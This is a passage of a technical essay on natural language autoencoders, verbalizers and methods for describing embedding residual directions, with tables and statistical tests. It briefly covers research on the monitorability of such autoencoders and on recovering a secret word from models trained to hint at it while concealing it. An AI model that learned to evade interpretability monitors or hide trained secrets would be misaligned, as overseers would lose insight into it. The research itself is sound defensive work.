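Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions of a model's activations can reveal things the model fails to report when it reads the text. They asked Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. If embeddings also carry such properties, those properties could remain in the residual even when the list includes the right question. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so using stronger models to answer the questions should help.

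Better reconstruction does not always produce more useful descriptions. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, every score improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the technique the model might have used to solve a mathematics problem. Rewarding true claims in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate, but using that reward for longer made them vague.

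### False descriptions that reconstruct well

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well from descriptions that are almost entirely false. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post, researchers trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and a second from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false.

| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
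|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before it | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction, but the second autoencoder's claims stayed almost entirely false. Even the usual version's claims became less accurate while its reconstructions improved.

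One likely explanation is that a small amount of correct information helps the reconstructor a lot. Claude almost always quoted the final word of the text correctly, even in the false summaries, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the final word still reached 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode. For example, if Claude invented a Portuguese origin for every text about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor could learn to associate "Portuguese" with that topic.

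These autoencoders were small, and their claims were less accurate than those of Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6, which was right in 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details. Yet Anthropic's version explained only 61% of the variance, less than either of the small ones, so reconstruction scores are a poor way to compare the accuracy of different systems' claims.

A description can also identify a vector perfectly without establishing that each of its claims is true. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a reconstructor pairs of descriptions and checked which one produced a vector closer to the real activation. The activation's own description produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons with descriptions from other conversations. When the alternative was a copy with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright",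 the original produced the closer vector only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 percentage points).

The test may understate how well the reconstructor recognises true claims, because Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. If the changed claim was already false, there was no reason to expect the original description to do better than the altered one. On the other hand, the reconstructor had been trained on this verbalizer's descriptions, and the test compared its results with the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

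*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also tests single claims by reversing them and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. It describes cases where the reconstruction depends on a claim's wording even though the claim is false, so this sensitivity is not enough to show that a claim is correct.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this follows from the training objective, which rewards a description only for picking out the right vector. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first helps explain how a model got from Dallas to Austin, the state capital. Similarly, "resembles posts on cooking forums" might pick out a residual direction precisely without showing whether it reflects food, informality or short sentences.

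### Describing a difference between vectors

A residual is the difference between an embedding and a prediction, so it may not resemble the vector of any real text. A verbalizer trained on ordinary activations might not describe it sensibly. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of generalisation with word analogies in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman" and checked whether the verbalizer's description of the result mentioned "queen".

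Across about 30,000 analogies and four language models, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected word when the activations came from the words' own positions. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word. An association with one of the added words alone could have produced the expected word, so the researchers looked separately at analogies in which the description of "woman", or its equivalent, never mentioned it. In those analogies, 77–82% of the combined vector's descriptions still named the expected word.

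They also worked with models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. They subtracted the original model's activation for the same prompt, which left a vector representing the effect of this training. Descriptions of this vector revealed the word for most of the models. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP on a similar task with Gemma. A single database search led to the secret word or a related one in 73% of attempts, compared with 80% for the activation oracle and 51% for the sparse autoencoder.

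These results are encouraging, but both kinds of difference had a fairly simple meaning that the researchers knew in advance. The residual left by a good question set may combine many weak properties with noise. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also rescale every vector to the same length before describing it, as the autoencoder requires, so a tiny, noisy residual would get as fluent a description as a large one.

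### What people saw in the photographs

People can also name directions. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied how judges decide whom to jail before trial. An algorithm given only defendants' mug shots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. According to an earlier version, *Algorithmic Behavioral Science*, the photographs remained highly predictive after controlling for race, skin colour, demographics and facial features known from previous research.

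Those known features correspond to a question set, and the algorithm's remaining predictive power corresponds to a residual that nobody has described. The two cases differ because the researchers were trying to explain judges' decisions, so they looked for features that affected the algorithm's predictions. A feature that stood out clearly in the photographs could still be irrelevant to their search.

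Ludwig and Mullainathan used a program that generates artificial faces to find out what the algorithm had detected. They changed the faces in the direction that altered the algorithm's prediction, and participants described what differed. Bocconi University's *When well groomed face keeps you out jail* reports that over 30% of participants identified the feature as "well-groomed". A second feature was how heavy the face looked. The researchers found that demographics and existing psychological research did not explain the new features, and that even experts had not known about them.

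Changing the same face along one direction shows what that direction represents more clearly than comparing texts from the two ends of a residual. A recipe and a news report differ in hundreds of ways, most of them unrelated to the direction. A researcher could come closer to the face experiment by having a language model rewrite one text many times and embedding all the versions. The most informative pairs would be far apart on the chosen direction and close together on the others.

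If 30 people independently describe a difference in similar words, the difference is probably visible. Thirty answers from the same language model are weaker evidence because they may share the same mistake.

### When to believe a description

A description of a direction should predict where new texts lie on it. To test this, researchers can turn the description into a yes/no question and have a model answer it for texts from the whole range, including the middle. The model should not see the texts' positions or the examples used to write the question. If the positions follow a bell curve, a question that splits them exactly in half explains only 64% of their variance, and one that picks out exactly the top 1% explains 7%. A correct description of something rare can therefore score low, so researchers should compare each score with the highest one possible for that number of yes answers.

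The score should also beat the scores of descriptions written for random directions. A language model can suggest a theme for almost any two piles of texts, and one of many suggestions may predict new positions fairly well. The researcher can run the same procedure on 99 random directions in the same residual, with the same number of suggestions for each. If the chosen direction is no easier to describe than a random one, it would get the best of the 100 scores only about 1% of the time. Balasubramanian and Feizi's main experiments compare HARP with other methods but not with random vectors, so they do not show how often HARP would find convincing concepts in a meaningless vector.

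Random directions are a demanding comparison because they can mix real properties of the texts. Shuffling the positions among the texts gives an easier comparison. Descriptions based on shuffled positions should predict no better than chance on new texts. If they do better, some information has leaked into the test.

Adding the question should also shrink the residual for texts outside the fit, though the reduction may be small even when the description is excellent. If a direction holds 3% of the residual's variance, a question that splits it perfectly in half removes 64% of that, or about 1.9% of the total. The question may remove more if its answers also predict positions on other directions. Almost any sensible question will remove something, so a fair test compares the reduction with those from other new questions.

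A description can pass all these tests and still name the wrong property. In a collection where most instructions are short, "Is the text short?" might predict the positions well and shrink the residual, even if the embedding responds to the presence of instructions rather than to length. Researchers can check this by changing one property at a time. They could lengthen a recipe without changing what it tells the reader to do, embed it again and see whether its position changes. Šekrst and Geld favour a similar standard, in which a false description would lead to a prediction that visibly fails.

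### Directions without a short description

Sometimes a direction is hard to describe because it mixes properties that are each easy to name. Suppose the residual contains two unrelated properties, whether a text gives instructions and whether it is in the first person, and they contribute equally to its variance. Separate directions for the two properties then capture no more variance than mixtures of them, so the method that finds the directions of greatest variance may return one direction that adds the properties and another that subtracts one from the other. First-person instructions lie at one end of the first direction, and texts with neither property lie at the other.

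A researcher trying to describe residual directions can look for ones on which most texts score close to zero, because many describable properties are absent from most texts. Sparse autoencoders use this idea. The researcher can also describe several directions together, as HARP does when deleting one direction fails to remove a theme.

A simple calculation shows why most directions cannot have good short descriptions. Suppose a residual has 768 dimensions and varies equally in all of them. Even with a billion questions, fewer than one direction in ten million would have a correlation of 0.3 or more with the answers to any one question. The problem is less severe in real residuals, which vary more in some directions than in others. But describable directions are probably exceptions, so researchers have to search for them.

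Other directions may combine many small effects. An embedding might shift slightly with each of several hundred words, and a direction that sums these shifts could predict something useful without having a theme. An accurate description would then be a list of words and weights. Balasubramanian and Feizi also point out that HARP cannot express a concept that depends on a combination no single direction can isolate. If a property depends on whether two answers agree, texts with two yeses and texts with two noes may lie together, and a reader could easily miss what they share.

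Failing to find a description is weak evidence that none exists. The collection may lack the right texts, as HARP's did for the bills, or the language model may fail to identify the property. Nobody had listed "well-groomed" among the features that might influence a judge until Ludwig and Mullainathan's participants compared the altered faces, though it is an ordinary word for something people can easily see.
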